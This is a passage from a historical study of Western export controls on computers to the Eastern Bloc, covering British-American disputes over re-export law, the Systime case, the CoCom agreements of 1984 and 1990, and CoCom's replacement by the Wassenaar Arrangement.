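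Some American companies had based their plans on the opposite idea. CDC licensed Eastern Bloc countries to make disc drives and printers, and had a subsidiary in Romania, ROM Control Data, to do this. Its managers believed that such licences would discourage their partners from developing their own equipment, according to Phenomenal World's *Supercomputer* (2021). In March 1976 the company's chief executive, William Norris, prepared a note for a Pentagon meeting in which he called the department's reviews of computer exports inconsistent. CDC's theory had some logic, since a country that can buy a good disc drive has less reason to develop one. But it depended on the partner remaining content with old technology. The Romanians mainly hoped that working with CDC would eventually get them a powerful computer, and the subsidiary lost money.

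*The East-West Trade Policies of America's CoCom Allies* reports that the British generally considered the Bucy report's recommendations on know-how "too restrictive and unworkable". They agreed that technology included expertise, technical data and patents as well as machines, but thought that controls were most practical for machines. A customs officer can stop a machine at the border but not a manufacturing method that an engineer has memorised. R. J. Carrick, a former British delegate to CoCom, defended written assurances about the use of software and hoped that the Bucy report would not change Western policy.

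Britain also had a commercial reason for disliking the proposal. It transferred technology to the East mainly by selling complete, ready-to-operate factories, many of them petrochemical plants, and such sales usually involve teaching the customer to run the plant. Unless restrictions on know-how were confined to a few military technologies, they would have threatened this business more than a limit on computer speed did. Britain had promised in 1969 to export no computer know-how, but that promise covered only one industry, in which it mostly wanted to sell finished machines.

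The panel's view gained support in the United States. According to Phenomenal World, the Export Administration Act of 1979 gave more weight to a technology's possible military uses and less to the customer's stated purpose or to whether another country could supply it. The reduced weight on foreign supply was unwelcome to allies who regularly argued that the Soviets could get the same goods elsewhere.

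### The computer for TASS

A numerical limit at least made the rules clear to exporters. The Carter administration made them less clear by blocking the sale of a computer for reasons unrelated to its power. In the summer of 1978 TASS, the Soviet news agency, was negotiating to buy a system from Sperry-Univac, partly to handle news of the 1980 Moscow Olympics. *Sperry Univac Computers Might Carry News of Moscow Olympics* (Allen, 1978) reports that when asked in July about the negotiations, a company spokesman said the subject was "too sensitive" to discuss.

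President Carter stopped the sale later that month in response to the Soviet trials of dissidents. The computer was worth $6.8 million, according to Time's *Is trade a good weapon?*. JTA's *Carter Takes Economic Action Against the Soviet Union* reported that he was expected to allow a much larger deal, a $144 million plant for making oil-drilling bits. Carter had apparently chosen a sale prominent enough to show displeasure but small enough to cost American industry little.

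The British and West German governments followed the American lead and discouraged their companies from bidding. France did not, and a group of French firms won a $20 million contract for an Iris 80 computer from CII-Honeywell Bull, with other equipment and software. In April 1979, after the French had won, Carter reversed his decision and allowed Sperry-Univac to sell. The French system would not be fully working until 1981, after the Olympics, so the American refusal caused some inconvenience but did not stop TASS from getting a computer.

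There is no evidence that ICL would have won the order. Even so, the British government had held its industry back out of loyalty to a policy that Washington abandoned nine months later, and the ally that ignored the policy got the business. The episode became a standard example of American inconsistency. West German officials mentioned it with bewilderment, and French officials criticised Carter's original refusal even though their own industry had profited from it.

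The Germans also worried that if the president could refuse an American company's licence because of a trial in Moscow, he could for similar reasons stop a European company from re-exporting a product with American parts. The same concern applied to Britain. A manufacturer could check its computer's PDR before signing a contract, but it could not predict how Washington would react to the next Soviet trial.

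## American re-export law in Britain in the 1980s

In the 1980s American re-export controls became a problem even for British companies that had no Soviet customers. Banks, leasing companies and dealers owned American computers, and the American government claimed the right to decide where those machines could go next. The British government rejected this claim in law but usually let companies decide whether to comply, because it could not replace the American supplies they would lose if they refused.

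### What the rule meant for a computer's owner

A British company that wanted to export a product with American parts needed two licences. The Department of Trade and Industry issued one under the CoCom rules, usually quickly. The US Commerce Department issued the other and often took up to three months, according to Paddy Ashdown, the Liberal MP who led the parliamentary protest. Hansard (1986) records his complaint that a single American component, however small, brought a product under the American rule.

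The obligation also continued after a computer was resold. Ashdown gave the example of a firm that bought an Apricot, a British-made microcomputer. If the machine was resold several times and ended up in Iran, Iraq or Syria five years later, the firm could technically be responsible.

The Commerce Department could fine offenders, but it usually blacklisted them. Geoffrey Pattie, the minister for information technology, told MPs in July 1986 that the Americans made it an offence to supply a blacklisted company with US-controlled goods. According to Ashdown, 80 per cent of the components in British high-technology products came from the United States, and nine of the ten largest computer companies in Britain were American subsidiaries. A blacklisted dealer would therefore have had little left to sell. Companies that used computers but did not sell them, such as banks, still needed spare parts,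 and Ashdown had heard that British users had enough for three to six weeks.

According to Hansard (1986), ICL, the only British-owned company among the ten, complained to the government about the controls in 1982. Ashdown said that a confidential ICL report had called the American attitude "technological imperialism".

### The pipeline dispute and the limits of British law

A dispute over gas turbines hardened British opinion. After Poland's government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped American companies from supplying equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies using American technology.

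British companies had already won pipeline contracts worth more than £200 million, according to Hansard (1982). An MP said that John Brown Engineering, a turbine maker in Clydebank, held more than £100 million of this work. Carter had only refused a licence to an American company in the TASS computer case, whereas Reagan was trying to stop European companies from fulfilling contracts they had already signed. West German officials had feared something similar.

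The UK Parliament's *Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980* gave ministers a way to resist American re-export law. They could make an order stating that another country's trade controls were damaging British interests by regulating what businesses did outside that country, and then direct a business in Britain not to comply. A company that knowingly disobeyed could be fined. The Act also let ministers forbid a company to give commercial documents to a foreign court or authority.

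Lord Cockfield, the trade secretary, made the order on 30 June. A minister described it as a legal preliminary with "an immediate declaratory effect" (Hansard, 1982), and it did not release anyone from a contract. On 2 August Cockfield directed John Brown and three other companies not to comply with the embargo. He told the House of Lords that the American claim was "repugnant in international law" (Hansard, 1982). He also thought it unfair that the United States kept shipping grain to the Soviet Union while its allies suffered most from the pipeline sanctions. Three more companies had received directions by early November. France and Italy had also defied the embargo, and Reagan lifted it on 13 November.

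The Act was less useful in the computer disputes. Pattie said it could stop companies in Britain from applying an American blacklist to one another, but it could not make a company in the United States ship a component to Britain. Computer makers constantly needed new American parts, unlike the pipeline firms, which had a few large contracts to finish. A general ban on obeying American rules might therefore have ruined the companies that ministers wanted to protect. Hansard (1993) lists every order and direction made under the Act up to March 1993, and none names a computer dispute.

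### IBM's letter to its British customers

On 22 December 1983 IBM wrote to its British customers that "transactions within the United Kingdom" involving its advanced systems needed American export licence approval. Ashdown took this to mean that a company would need the US government's permission to move one of these computers from one British office to another.

He raised it in the Commons on 17 February 1984. According to Hansard (1984), he did not blame IBM, which he understood to be under great pressure from the American government. He quoted a Commerce Department warning of "big trouble" for any company that moved licensed goods within Britain without permission. A Defense Department spokesman had threatened a complete embargo against any country that refused to comply. These were statements to the press, and Washington never imposed such an embargo on Britain, but a company that depended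 on American spare parts could not safely ignore them.

Norman Tebbit, the trade and industry secretary, had just returned from Washington. In Ashdown's paraphrase, Tebbit had said that companies should obey British law but look after their commercial interests. Ashdown called this "Janus-faced". Tebbit's position made clear that a company was legally free to ignore IBM's letter, but gave no guidance on what to do if its supplies stopped. In April the trade minister, Paul Channon, promised to take up the case of any firm in difficulty and said that the 1980 Act was available as a last resort (Hansard, 1984).

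It is hard to tell how much practical harm the letter did. By June 1985 the government had received several copies of it but "no complaints of practical difficulties", according to Hansard (1985). Ashdown said that the companies that came to him feared retaliation from the Commerce Department and would not let him name them, so the lack of complaints is weak evidence that the letter did little harm. But Ashdown did not identify any private company that had lost business because it could not move a computer within Britain.

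His best example was the government's own Cray supercomputer. He said that in May 1986 the Americans had refused to let the Department of Energy move it from Harwell to London University without their formal approval, and that British officials were still asking for permission in July.

The Ministry of Defence had avoided a similar restriction. IBM had a supplementary sales form that limited the movement of its mainframes, but the form was not part of the terms that the government's purchasing agency negotiated for the ministry (Hansard, 1986). A large customer could evidently refuse the condition, although a small leasing company probably could not. In October 1984 the government declined to ask the Director General of Fair Trading to investigate IBM and three other suppliers for trying to enforce American export rules in Britain (Hansard, 1984).

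The British government's legal position was much firmer than its conduct. In a letter to Ashdown on 3 July 1985, the Attorney General, Sir Michael Havers, called the American claims "an unwarranted encroachment on UK jurisdiction and contrary to international law". His opinion gave companies little protection, because no British court could order the Commerce Department to license a shipment. American suppliers could also write the re-export rules into their contracts, so customers who signed had promised to follow the rules whatever their standing in international law. Firms that refused could lose their American supplies. Channon said in May 1986 that the American authorities were well aware of Britain's views on this (Hansard, 1986).

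### The Systime case

The American rules severely affected Systime, a computer company in Leeds. It bought computers from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American manufacturer, and resold them with its own software and additional parts. By 1981 it had a turnover of more than £30 million and about 1,200 employees.

Most of the public account of Systime's troubles comes from a speech by Michael Meadowcroft, a Liberal MP from Leeds, on 25 February 1986 (Hansard, 1986). According to Meadowcroft, Systime discovered in 1979 that it could buy DEC's machines about 25 per cent more cheaply in the United States than from DEC's British subsidiary. DEC tried to end the American supply, Systime brought an antitrust action, and DEC agreed to continue part of the supply. DEC was therefore Systime's main supplier as well as a competitor with a grievance against it.

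By the end of 1982 Systime urgently needed new capital. According to Meadowcroft, when Systime met its bankers and British officials in January 1983, DEC's representatives presented a private detective agency's accusations that Systime had copied DEC's software, broken American export rules and sent 400 DEC computers to the Eastern Bloc disguised as juke boxes. Systime then let DEC audit its books. Meadowcroft said the audit produced no evidence for the more extravagant claims, but Systime's plan to sell shares had already failed.

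The Commerce Department also investigated, and Systime admitted certain breaches of the re-export rules. Meadowcroft said, without giving a date, that the department fined Systime $400,000 for sending computers to Pakistan, Iraq, South Africa and other destinations without American permission. The fine was only about 1 per cent of Systime's 1981 turnover, so the other consequences were probably worse. The department took control over Systime's sales, and the company found it almost impossible to buy from any American supplier. In early 1986 Washington refused to let it fill an order worth several million pounds from West Germany, a CoCom member.

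Meadowcroft alleged that DEC had run a campaign to destroy Systime and that the American case rested on illegally taken documents. Pattie replied that he had seen no evidence of unlawful conduct by DEC and asked Meadowcroft to produce any. He also said that Systime had asked the government to stay out of the case. Meadowcroft accepted this but explained that the company had hoped for a financial settlement with DEC, which proved impossible. Britain did formally protest to the American authorities, according to Hansard (1986).

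The export case was only one cause of Systime's decline, which Pattie blamed on the strain of rapid growth and a weak computer market. By 1983 Systime faced "almost certain failure" without outside money, according to Hansard (1985). That year Control Data, the American company that had tried to sell the Cyber 76 to Moscow, bought a minority stake, and by early 1985 it owned more than 90 per cent of Systime. A year later Systime had about 400 employees and had lost its profitable maintenance contracts to DEC.

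Systime needed money before the Commerce Department acted, so the department did not cause the original crisis. But Systime was trying to recover by selling computers, which it could hardly do without a supply of them. The case also shows how a supplier could benefit from re-export control without breaking any law, since DEC could gain from the investigation of a competitor that depended on its products.

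### Weak enforcement or unfair competition

American officials had reason to doubt that their allies could enforce the embargo. Once an American computer reached Britain, they normally had to rely on British officials to find out where it went next. British penalties had sometimes been light. In the 1959 case of naval engine parts that reached China, the firm paid £3,000 plus costs, according to *Swimming with the coelacanth*. In April 1984 CIA director William Casey said his agency had details of 300 Western European firms it suspected of involvement in the illicit trade. Channon told MPs that month that several people were facing charges over exports to Eastern Europe, and that Britain had decided to put more into enforcement, which suggests that the earlier effort had been inadequate.

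According to a summary of the 1985 American export law held in the Reagan Library, Washington's aims with its allies included uniform penalties throughout CoCom and more on-site inspections by national authorities, to check that goods sent from one member to another stayed with the stated user. Both measures would have addressed weak enforcement directly, without requiring Britain to accept American jurisdiction.

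The re-export rules covered much more than that problem. The CoCom embargo did not cover Pakistan, Iraq or South Africa, so even perfect British enforcement of it would not have stopped Systime's sales there. Computers may also have reached the Soviet Union through American exporters' own violations. Kilborn (1984) reported in *U.S. Fines Digital $1.5 Million*, a New York Times article, that the Commerce Department had fined DEC for violations that might have let the Soviet Union obtain one or two of its computers. DEC denied wrongdoing. The fine was the largest yet for export violations. The risk of such fines gave American suppliers a strong reason to impose conditions on their British customers.

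Channon objected that the United States negotiated common controls with its allies in CoCom and then substituted its own judgement for theirs. Britain could block changes to CoCom's rules but had no say in the US Commerce Department's decisions. Ian Lloyd, a Conservative MP, was more sympathetic to Washington. He asked Ashdown how the Americans should meet the threat from technology transfer if IBM withdrew its letter. Ashdown agreed that the West needed controls but did not think the United States should treat an ally this way.

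Ashdown's evidence that the controls favoured American sellers was mixed. Plasma Technology, a Bristol company, lost a £1 million Chinese order for chip-making equipment to an American-owned rival because it could not get an export licence. But Ashdown blamed CoCom's rules for that loss, not American re-export law. His trade figures were also unreliable. In February 1984 he said American high-technology trade with China had grown from $71 million to $500 million, and in April he gave the same numbers in pounds. By 1986 he no longer suggested that Washington intended to help American companies, only that those companies were taking advantage of the rules.

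This narrower complaint is convincing. A British exporter using American parts had to satisfy two governments, and could lose a customer during the three months it waited for the second. Some of the burden also fell on Americans. Pattie warned that the extra requirements discouraged British companies from buying American components. Tebbit expected American companies trading in Britain to suffer most, according to Hansard (1984). In an undated paper, the Senior Interdepartmental Group on International Economic Policy, a committee of American officials, acknowledged that such controls could harm American business abroad and place unfair burdens on firms caught between two governments.

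### What the two governments settled

British and American officials discussed the legal question in 1981 and again in early 1983, but the British found the talks too theoretical. Before Margaret Thatcher's visit to Washington in September 1983, the US Embassy in London reported that the Foreign Office wanted an informal channel for early warning of disputes (*US Ambassador (London) to Secretary of State (extraterritoriality)*). The embassy supported the idea. It thought more legal debate would probably be fruitless, because the United States would not renounce its export law and Britain would not give up the principle that a country's jurisdiction is territorial.

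On 23 November 1984 Channon announced that the two governments would consult each other when American export controls threatened to cause problems for people or companies in Britain, or when Britain was considering using the 1980 Act against the controls (Hansard 1984). This gave Washington advance notice if Britain planned to use its main legal defence. The governments confirmed the arrangements in a confidential exchange, which a minister described as "principally procedural" (Hansard 1985).

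Under its 1985 export law, the United States still claimed control over goods abroad, and Britain continued to object, according to Hansard (1985). However, Congress required licensing decisions within 30 working days for shipments from the United States to CoCom countries. This helped British companies that bought American equipment, but they still needed permission to resell it. Between 1983 and March 1986, Britain took up about 20 re-export cases with Washington, according to Hansard (1986).

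A new American licensing scheme then let British importers apply to become approved customers. Approved customers would not need a separate American licence for each purchase, but American officials might inspect their books. Geoffrey Robinson, speaking for the Labour opposition, said that agreeing to such inspections would amount to accepting American law in Britain. When the government consulted the industry, companies were unenthusiastic but did not want to lose access to the scheme. They seem to have cared more about reliable supplies than the legal principle. In July 1986 Pattie was still considering the American request and said he could not grant it unconditionally.

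IBM told Ashdown in 1986 that its letter still applied. Pattie offered to ask American companies whether they would vary their terms, but when Ashdown later asked when the government would request the letter's withdrawal, another minister replied in Hansard that there was "no such commitment". The wider legal disagreement continued, and in October 1992 Britain used the 1980 Act again, this time to forbid British businesses to comply with American restrictions on trade with Cuba.

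## The 1984 computer agreement and the end of CoCom

In the early 1980s, CoCom still used computer rules that its members had negotiated in 1974–75, before microcomputers were common. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Western exporters could no longer ask for exceptions to these rules for Soviet customers. The members agreed on new limits in July 1984 but greatly relaxed them in 1990, after communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe.

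### After Afghanistan

President Carter responded to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan by refusing all licences for technology exports to the Soviet Union. The allies then adopted a "no exceptions" policy in CoCom, agreeing not to propose individual sales of embargoed goods to the Soviet Union while the occupation lasted (Wallerstein and Snyder). They also stopped seeking exceptions for Poland after its government banned the Solidarity trade union, according to the New York Times report *Allies Curb Computers for Soviet* (Lewis, 1984).

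The new policy made the limits in the embargo list much more important. In the 1970s, a computer above the limit could still go to the Soviet Union if British and American officials were satisfied with the customer, as they eventually were at Serpukhov. The new policy ruled out such case-by-case approvals, so Britain had more reason to care where CoCom set the limit.

The Reagan administration wanted a wider embargo. It had evidence from "Farewell", a double agent who gave French intelligence the Soviet shopping list for Western technology in 1979–81, with the sum budgeted for each item. In January 1982 American officials asked CoCom to control equipment that contributed less directly to military strength. The other members overwhelmingly rejected this, according to British Cabinet Office reports in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Chancellor's Papers on COCOM and Other Defence Matters*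 (1983). But they agreed to give priority to the items that most worried the Americans during the next list review, which began late that year.

### Mainframe rules for home computers

By 1984, manufacturers were putting microprocessors, which fit a computer's processor on a single chip, into many ordinary goods. The trade minister, Paul Channon, acknowledged in a debate that April that the computer rules were badly out of date. Even a programmable pocket calculator needed an export licence, although customs officers could waive it for a traveller's own calculator, according to Hansard. Paddy Ashdown said in the same debate that the ZX80, a cheap British home computer, had disappeared from duty-free sale at Heathrow, apparently because of American pressure.

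The rules also obstructed trade between allies. In May 1984 British customs officers held up 20 monitors and eight disk drives that a small exporter, Michael Hambly, was sending to Belgium, a CoCom member. Hansard (1984) records that Channon blamed Hambly's shipping agents, who had left the drives off the paperwork. But Channon had also conceded that the export order was imprecise. It did not mention disk drives, which officials controlled as "specialised parts". Hambly was certain he had lost the customer, who had been buying £5,000 to £15,000 of equipment a month.

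American officials believed that even small computers could be dangerous. Richard Perle, the assistant defense secretary who led the campaign for tighter controls, told British journalists that the United States used the Apple II to target nuclear weapons. Norman Tebbit, the trade and industry secretary, had told the Americans that it would be counterproductive to control Acorn computers, which were on sale on almost any British high street. Both men may have been right about the machines. But a computer's military value justifies an embargo only if the embargo can keep the computer from the buyer, and anyone could have bought an Acorn in a British shop and carried it to the Eastern Bloc in a suitcase.

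### Britain's position in the talks

In February 1983 the Cabinet Office described computers as the most important item on which the United States disagreed with everyone else. Officials advised British negotiators to judge each American proposal on its merits and support the good ones vigorously. To avoid leaving Britain exposed, the negotiators were also to stay close to France and West Germany, which were likely to oppose the Americans anyway. Officials feared that a quarrel over exports could damage Britain's defence, nuclear and intelligence exchanges with the United States, from which Britain received more than it gave.

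British computer companies were less cautious. By July 1983 they had told the government they preferred the existing rules, though unsatisfactory, to the American proposals on hardware and software.

Meanwhile, the government was preparing to enforce the embargo more strictly. Officials proposed about thirty more staff, at a cost of up to £300,000 a year, including specialist customs investigators and technical experts who could identify suspect shipments. They told Margaret Thatcher that Britain needed stricter enforcement for its own security, and that it would also show the Americans that Britain shared their concerns. Thatcher agreed on 1 August. This was an inexpensive way to gain American goodwill, because catching smugglers cost law-abiding British exporters much less than a longer embargo list would have.

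### The agreement of 12 July 1984

CoCom's members reached agreement in principle on computers, software and telephone switching on 12 July 1984, after a review that had lasted 22 months. They kept the processing data rate (PDR) as the measure of a computer's power. The main bands, as reported by Lachica (1985), in *Controls on Exports Of Some Computers Are Lifted by U.S*, and Mann (1985), in *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*, were:

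| PDR (million bits per second) | Rule for sales to the Eastern Bloc |
|---|---|
| Below 2, with up to 1.15 million bits of memory | No licence needed |
| 5 to 15 | The exporting government decides, and reports its sales to CoCom every month |
| 28 to 48 | CoCom reviews the sale for 30 days and looks on it favourably if the buyer is suitable |
| Above 48 | Every member must agree |

The memory limit in the first row was about 144,000 characters. *Computer Export Rules Due* (Schrage, 1984) reported that the new rules freed the Commodore 64 and the Apple IIe, but that officials still meant to stop the diversion of more powerful desktop machines such as the Apple Macintosh. The limits were higher for computers inside other products, provided those products were not themselves controlled. The PDR limit was 28 million for a computer that was integral to the product and 5 million for one that could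 be removed without impairing the product.

The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc* (1984) reports that the new ceiling of 48 million was 50 per cent higher than the old one. The old ceiling was therefore 32 million, the figure Nixon had chosen in 1974, so the allies had probably accepted his number in the last review. Thirteen years after the dispute over Serpukhov, ICL's 1906A, rated at 44 million, would have been below the new ceiling.

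American officials disagreed about what the ceiling meant. The Defense Department called it a "red line", above which sales to the Soviet bloc were effectively banned. Commerce Department officials told Mann that CoCom had explicitly rejected a red line, and that a sale above 48 million could go ahead if every member consented. The disagreement made little difference to Soviet buyers while the no-exceptions policy lasted. The Commerce officials were also unsure whether a single objection could block a sale between 28 and 48 million.

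The members also introduced several new controls:

- **Small but powerful machines.** They banned "ruggedized" computers, which can survive rough handling on a battlefield, and restricted fast minicomputers that could help design chips or run military command systems.
- **Software.** For the first time they controlled some advanced programs, including those for linking computers, computer-aided design and artificial intelligence.
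- **Telephone exchanges.** They banned sales of the most advanced computer-controlled exchanges for four years, according to Getler (1984), in *Allies Agree to Restrict Computer Sales to East Bloc*.
- **Know-how.** They agreed to withhold the designs and technology for making computers.

Ashdown attacked the software rules as unworkable. He had heard that the definitions were loose enough to cover about 100,000 programs, even for export to friendly countries, and asked how officials would stop someone sending a program down a telephone line. Channon replied that only strategically significant software would be controlled, but he did not answer the question about telephone lines during the debate. Stephen Bryen, a Pentagon official, admitted to Schrage that enforcement would be "problematic" because software was so easy to copy and transmit.

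### What London and Washington gained

Channon called the outcome "a considerable success for the United Kingdom". He had a good case on hardware. The United States had pressed for a sharp reduction in the power of the computers that members could sell, but accepted an increase instead. The agreement also freed the cheap home computers that British companies made. But the limit rose by only 50 per cent after ten years, and computers had improved by far more than that since it was set.

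Perle presented the ban on know-how as a major American success, but it was a smaller concession for Britain than for some other allies. Britain had already promised the United States such a ban in 1969, and by July 1983 it was controlling the technology behind items on the embargo list. Britain gave up more on telephone exchanges, where it and France had resisted the American proposals. The agreement at least set common technical limits, so that British companies would not lose permitted contracts to a less scrupulous ally.

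British manufacturers expected only modest sales from the relaxed rules. *Relaxed Rules for Computer Exports Spur Interest in Soviet-Bloc Markets* (Calonius and Karlin, 1984) reported that Sinclair had recently sold 400 small ZX81 computers to Czechoslovakia and had no other orders in prospect. An executive at Oric, another British maker, doubted that all of Eastern Europe would buy 100,000 microcomputers in the next year, compared with about two million in Britain. Even with CoCom's permission, ACT, which made the Apricot, planned to ask its 20 to 30 component suppliers, most of them American, whether they objected before it sold anything to the Eastern Bloc.

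### Into British law

The agreement took more than a year to become British law. All the members promised to respect the new limits on telephone exchanges from 12 July, but the rest of the agreement had to wait for governments to formally approve it (Hansard, 1984). The Department of Trade and Industry explained the changes to companies in an open letter on 27 July (Hansard, 1984). CoCom settled the details on computers on 1 January 1985, the day the American rules took effect. Channon then hoped to have a British order ready in March, but by May he was blaming "technical difficulties" for the delay (Hansard, 1985).

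The UK Government's *Export of Goods (Control) Order 1985* (1985) came into force on 25 July 1985, almost seven months after American exporters had begun using the new rules. Channon had promised to apply the old British rules as flexibly as he could in the meantime, but British telephone companies had still faced the new restrictions for a year before computer companies fully benefited from the looser rules.

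Ministers made the order under the same emergency Act of 1939 that had supported the embargo from the start. It banned the export of technological documents about controlled goods to fifteen communist countries, unless the documents were generally available to the public. It defined software as programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression". This covered a program on a disk or tape but apparently not one sent down a telephone line, so the gap Ashdown had identified was real.

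CoCom also divided its control list into four segments and reviewed one each year, to keep the rules from becoming outdated again. Computers and software were in the second segment (Hansard 1985). The reform was sensible, but it could not make the members agree. In 1987 it emerged that Toshiba's machine-tool company and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg had illegally sold the Soviet Union equipment that the Soviets used to make quieter submarine propellers. Wallerstein and Snyder write that the scandal ended any serious prospect of looser American controls under Reagan. CoCom still lifted controls on some slower personal computers in January 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times.

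### The relaxation of 1990

The fall of the Berlin Wall in November 1989 weakened the case for an embargo on Eastern Europe. West Germany pressed hardest for change, according to *Controls Still Needed on High Technology Exports to the U.S.S.R* (McLaughlin 1990), a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. Some members of the West German parliament had already proposed abolishing CoCom. IBM and other American companies, with support in Congress, also wanted to sell in the East. CoCom's talks stalled in February 1990, largely because of American resistance, but on 2 May President George H. W. Bush proposed a sweeping relaxation of controls. CoCom adopted his main proposals on computers at a meeting in Paris on 6–7 June. On 6 June, the House of Representatives voted by 312 to 86 for a bill that went further.

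Members removed 38 of the 116 items on the industrial list. Tech Monitor, a computer industry news service, reported the new limits for computers, which took effect on 1 July:

| PDR (million bits per second) | What changed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 275 | Free of control | IBM AS/400, DEC MicroVAX 3000 |
| Up to 1,000 | Companies could apply for a licence | ICL 3980, IBM 3090E |
| Up to 2,000 | Favourable consideration for Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia | None given |

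The limit for free sale was now almost six times the 1984 ceiling. According to McLaughlin, Bush's proposal allowed sales to civilian customers below an intermediate limit of 550 million. McLaughlin thought the relaxation was going too fast, because the Soviet Union still had about 30,000 nuclear warheads and Eastern Europe needed economic reform more than advanced computers. His argument was stronger for restricting Soviet purchases than Polish or Hungarian ones.

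To get better terms, the three favoured countries had to end all intelligence cooperation with the Soviet Union, ensure that buyers used the goods only for civilian purposes, and prevent the goods from being re-exported. CoCom's members would decide together whether each country had done enough. In the Ferranti case, Poland had seemed unlikely to give even a promise about re-exports, but by 1990 its new government wanted Western technology and had much less reason to protect Soviet interests.

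This verification also differed from the safeguards of the 1970s. At Serpukhov, ICL's engineers had watched one computer, whereas CoCom was now asking whole governments to police their own companies. By May 1991, all three countries had promised to set up export controls, and CoCom was considering ending its restrictions on them.

The Soviet Union still had to apply case by case for the most powerful machines, but the United States had become more willing to approve them. In August 1990 the Commerce Department let Control Data sell the Soviets six mainframes worth $32 million for safety studies of civilian nuclear reactors. They were the most powerful computers the West had ever sent there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. OKs Mainframe Sale to Soviets*. In 1977 the department had refused to let the same company sell them one Cyber 76 for weather forecasting.

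Telephone networks remained an exception. The United States blocked a fibre-optic line across the Soviet Union, partly because its National Security Agency would have found the calls harder to intercept. Britain stopped a less advanced system proposed by Cable & Wireless. Britain's reasons are unclear, but it benefited from American intelligence and may have shared the concern.

### A new measure of power

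In May 1991 CoCom agreed on a shorter "core list", which halved the number of controlled items starting that September (Tech Monitor). The White House said this ended controls on most of the computers that the United States exported. By then CoCom was also replacing the PDR with composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops).

CTP counted how many operations, rather than bits, a computer could in theory process in a second, adjusted for the length of the numbers it worked on. It was "composite" because officials combined the ratings of linked processors into one figure for the whole machine. This closed the PDR's loophole for computers with many modest processors.

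The new measure, CTP, was still theoretical, and a computer's real speed depended on the task. It also relied on officials being able to control the whole machine, which was becoming difficult. *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994) uses the example of the transputer, a microprocessor from the British company Inmos that customers could easily link to others. Hundreds of transputers made a very fast computer, and Russian factories could make the circuit boards for them. Goodman and colleagues, some of them Russian computer scientists, thought it was harder to write software that made so many processors work together efficiently. CTP fixed a flaw in the arithmetic, but an exporter could still sell the parts of a supercomputer without selling a machine above the limit.

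The numbers also went out of date quickly. In 1992 the US Commerce Department defined a high-performance computer as one rated at 195 Mtops. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop was rated at 6,000 to 12,000 Mtops (McLoughlin and Fergusson, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, 2006).

### Supercomputer rules without Britain

The United States and Japan made nearly all the world's supercomputers, and in 1984 they agreed on rules for selling them to other countries. The agreement supplemented CoCom by covering sales to non-communist buyers, who might use the machines to design nuclear weapons. The two governments revised it in 1986, 1990 and 1994. Johnston (1998) reports in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* that under President Bush they agreed to require security safeguards for all exports above 195 Mtops.

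Britain was not a party to the agreement. Its mainframe industry had given it a strong position in the 1969 talks, but it had no comparable position in supercomputers, which its government bought from the American company Cray.

The difference showed in 1993, when the Clinton administration proposed relaxing its controls by raising the supercomputer threshold from 195 to 2,000 Mtops. Japan protested that the Americans had acted unilaterally, and it refused to go higher than 1,500. The Commerce Department's new rules, published in February 1994, also defined supercomputers as machines of 1,500 Mtops or more (Federal Register (1994)). Japan seems to have influenced the American figure because it made competing machines.

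Britain had a smaller part in the related changes to CoCom's rules. Washington announced its plans on 26 August 1993 but did not present them to CoCom until 30 September. The members agreed on 5 October. When an MP asked about the decision, the trade minister, Richard Needham, could say only that his officials had been present and that Britain was working out how to apply it (Hansard, 1993). Britain had usually wanted looser controls and had little reason to object, so the quick agreement does not prove that it was powerless. But this time the Americans announced their policy first, whereas they had spent almost two years negotiating with their allies before the 1984 agreement.

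### CoCom closes

CoCom closed on 31 March 1994. The Soviet Union no longer existed, and the members could not agree on which countries to control instead. The British prime minister, John Major, had told President Clinton he agreed it was time to end the committee. According to *Pages 125-127 from FCO 177-1357* (2023), an archive's summary of his message, he thought CoCom's complex procedures were no longer needed for trade with Russia and the other former communist countries. He wanted each government to decide for itself on sensitive exports to them, and the major suppliers to apply equally tough standards to countries such as Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. He also wanted the former members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, to take part in the new system.

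Negotiations on CoCom's replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, ended in July 1996. Like CoCom, it has common lists of weapons and dual-use goods, which members apply through their own laws. It is not directed at any particular country. Members report their dual-use exports twice a year and notify one another within 60 days when they refuse a licence for a sensitive item. In December 2005 they replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance, which counts only additions and multiplications of long numbers.

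Most importantly, no member of Wassenaar can block another's sale, as members of CoCom could. A government may even approve a sale that another member has just refused, a practice known as undercutting. Wassenaar thus adopted the principle that Britain had defended against the Americans in CoCom in 1959.

Critics thought this removed a useful check. Bryen, by then out of government, told Congress in September 1993 that Western governments would have been more careful about what they sold to Iraq if their licences had needed to pass international review. CoCom was a poor example of such a review, because it had covered communist countries rather than Iraq. But its members did give up the power to block each other's sales. In 1970 the United States could stop the Serpukhov sale by objecting in Paris. Under Wassenaar it could have tried to persuade Britain to refuse the licence, but it could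 have blocked the sale only through its own control over the American parts.

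## Whether the embargo held back Eastern Bloc computing

CoCom restricted computer sales for 36 years, and for almost all of that time Eastern Bloc computing was well behind the West's. The embargo may not have been the main reason. Soviet computer makers also worked to central plans, with poor components and little contact with their customers, and from the late 1960s they mostly copied American designs. Measuring how much the embargo widened the gap would require knowing how far behind the Eastern Bloc would have been if it could have bought anything it could afford.

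Every centrally planned economy with a computer industry was under the embargo, so there is no unembargoed one to compare them with. Narrower comparisons are possible because some Western technology got through. For example, the Soviets bought one complete factory from Japan. East Germany and the Soviet Union also built computers for the same project, with very different results.

### How far behind

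Researchers usually measured the gap by matching a Soviet computer with an earlier American one of similar capability and counting the years between them. The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) published such a comparison in *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), using work by the economist Martin Cave. In that comparison, the gap is the time between the first commercial installation in the United States and the first industrial production in the Soviet Union.

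| American computer | Soviet counterpart | Soviet date | Lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 650 | Ural 1 | 1955 | 1 |
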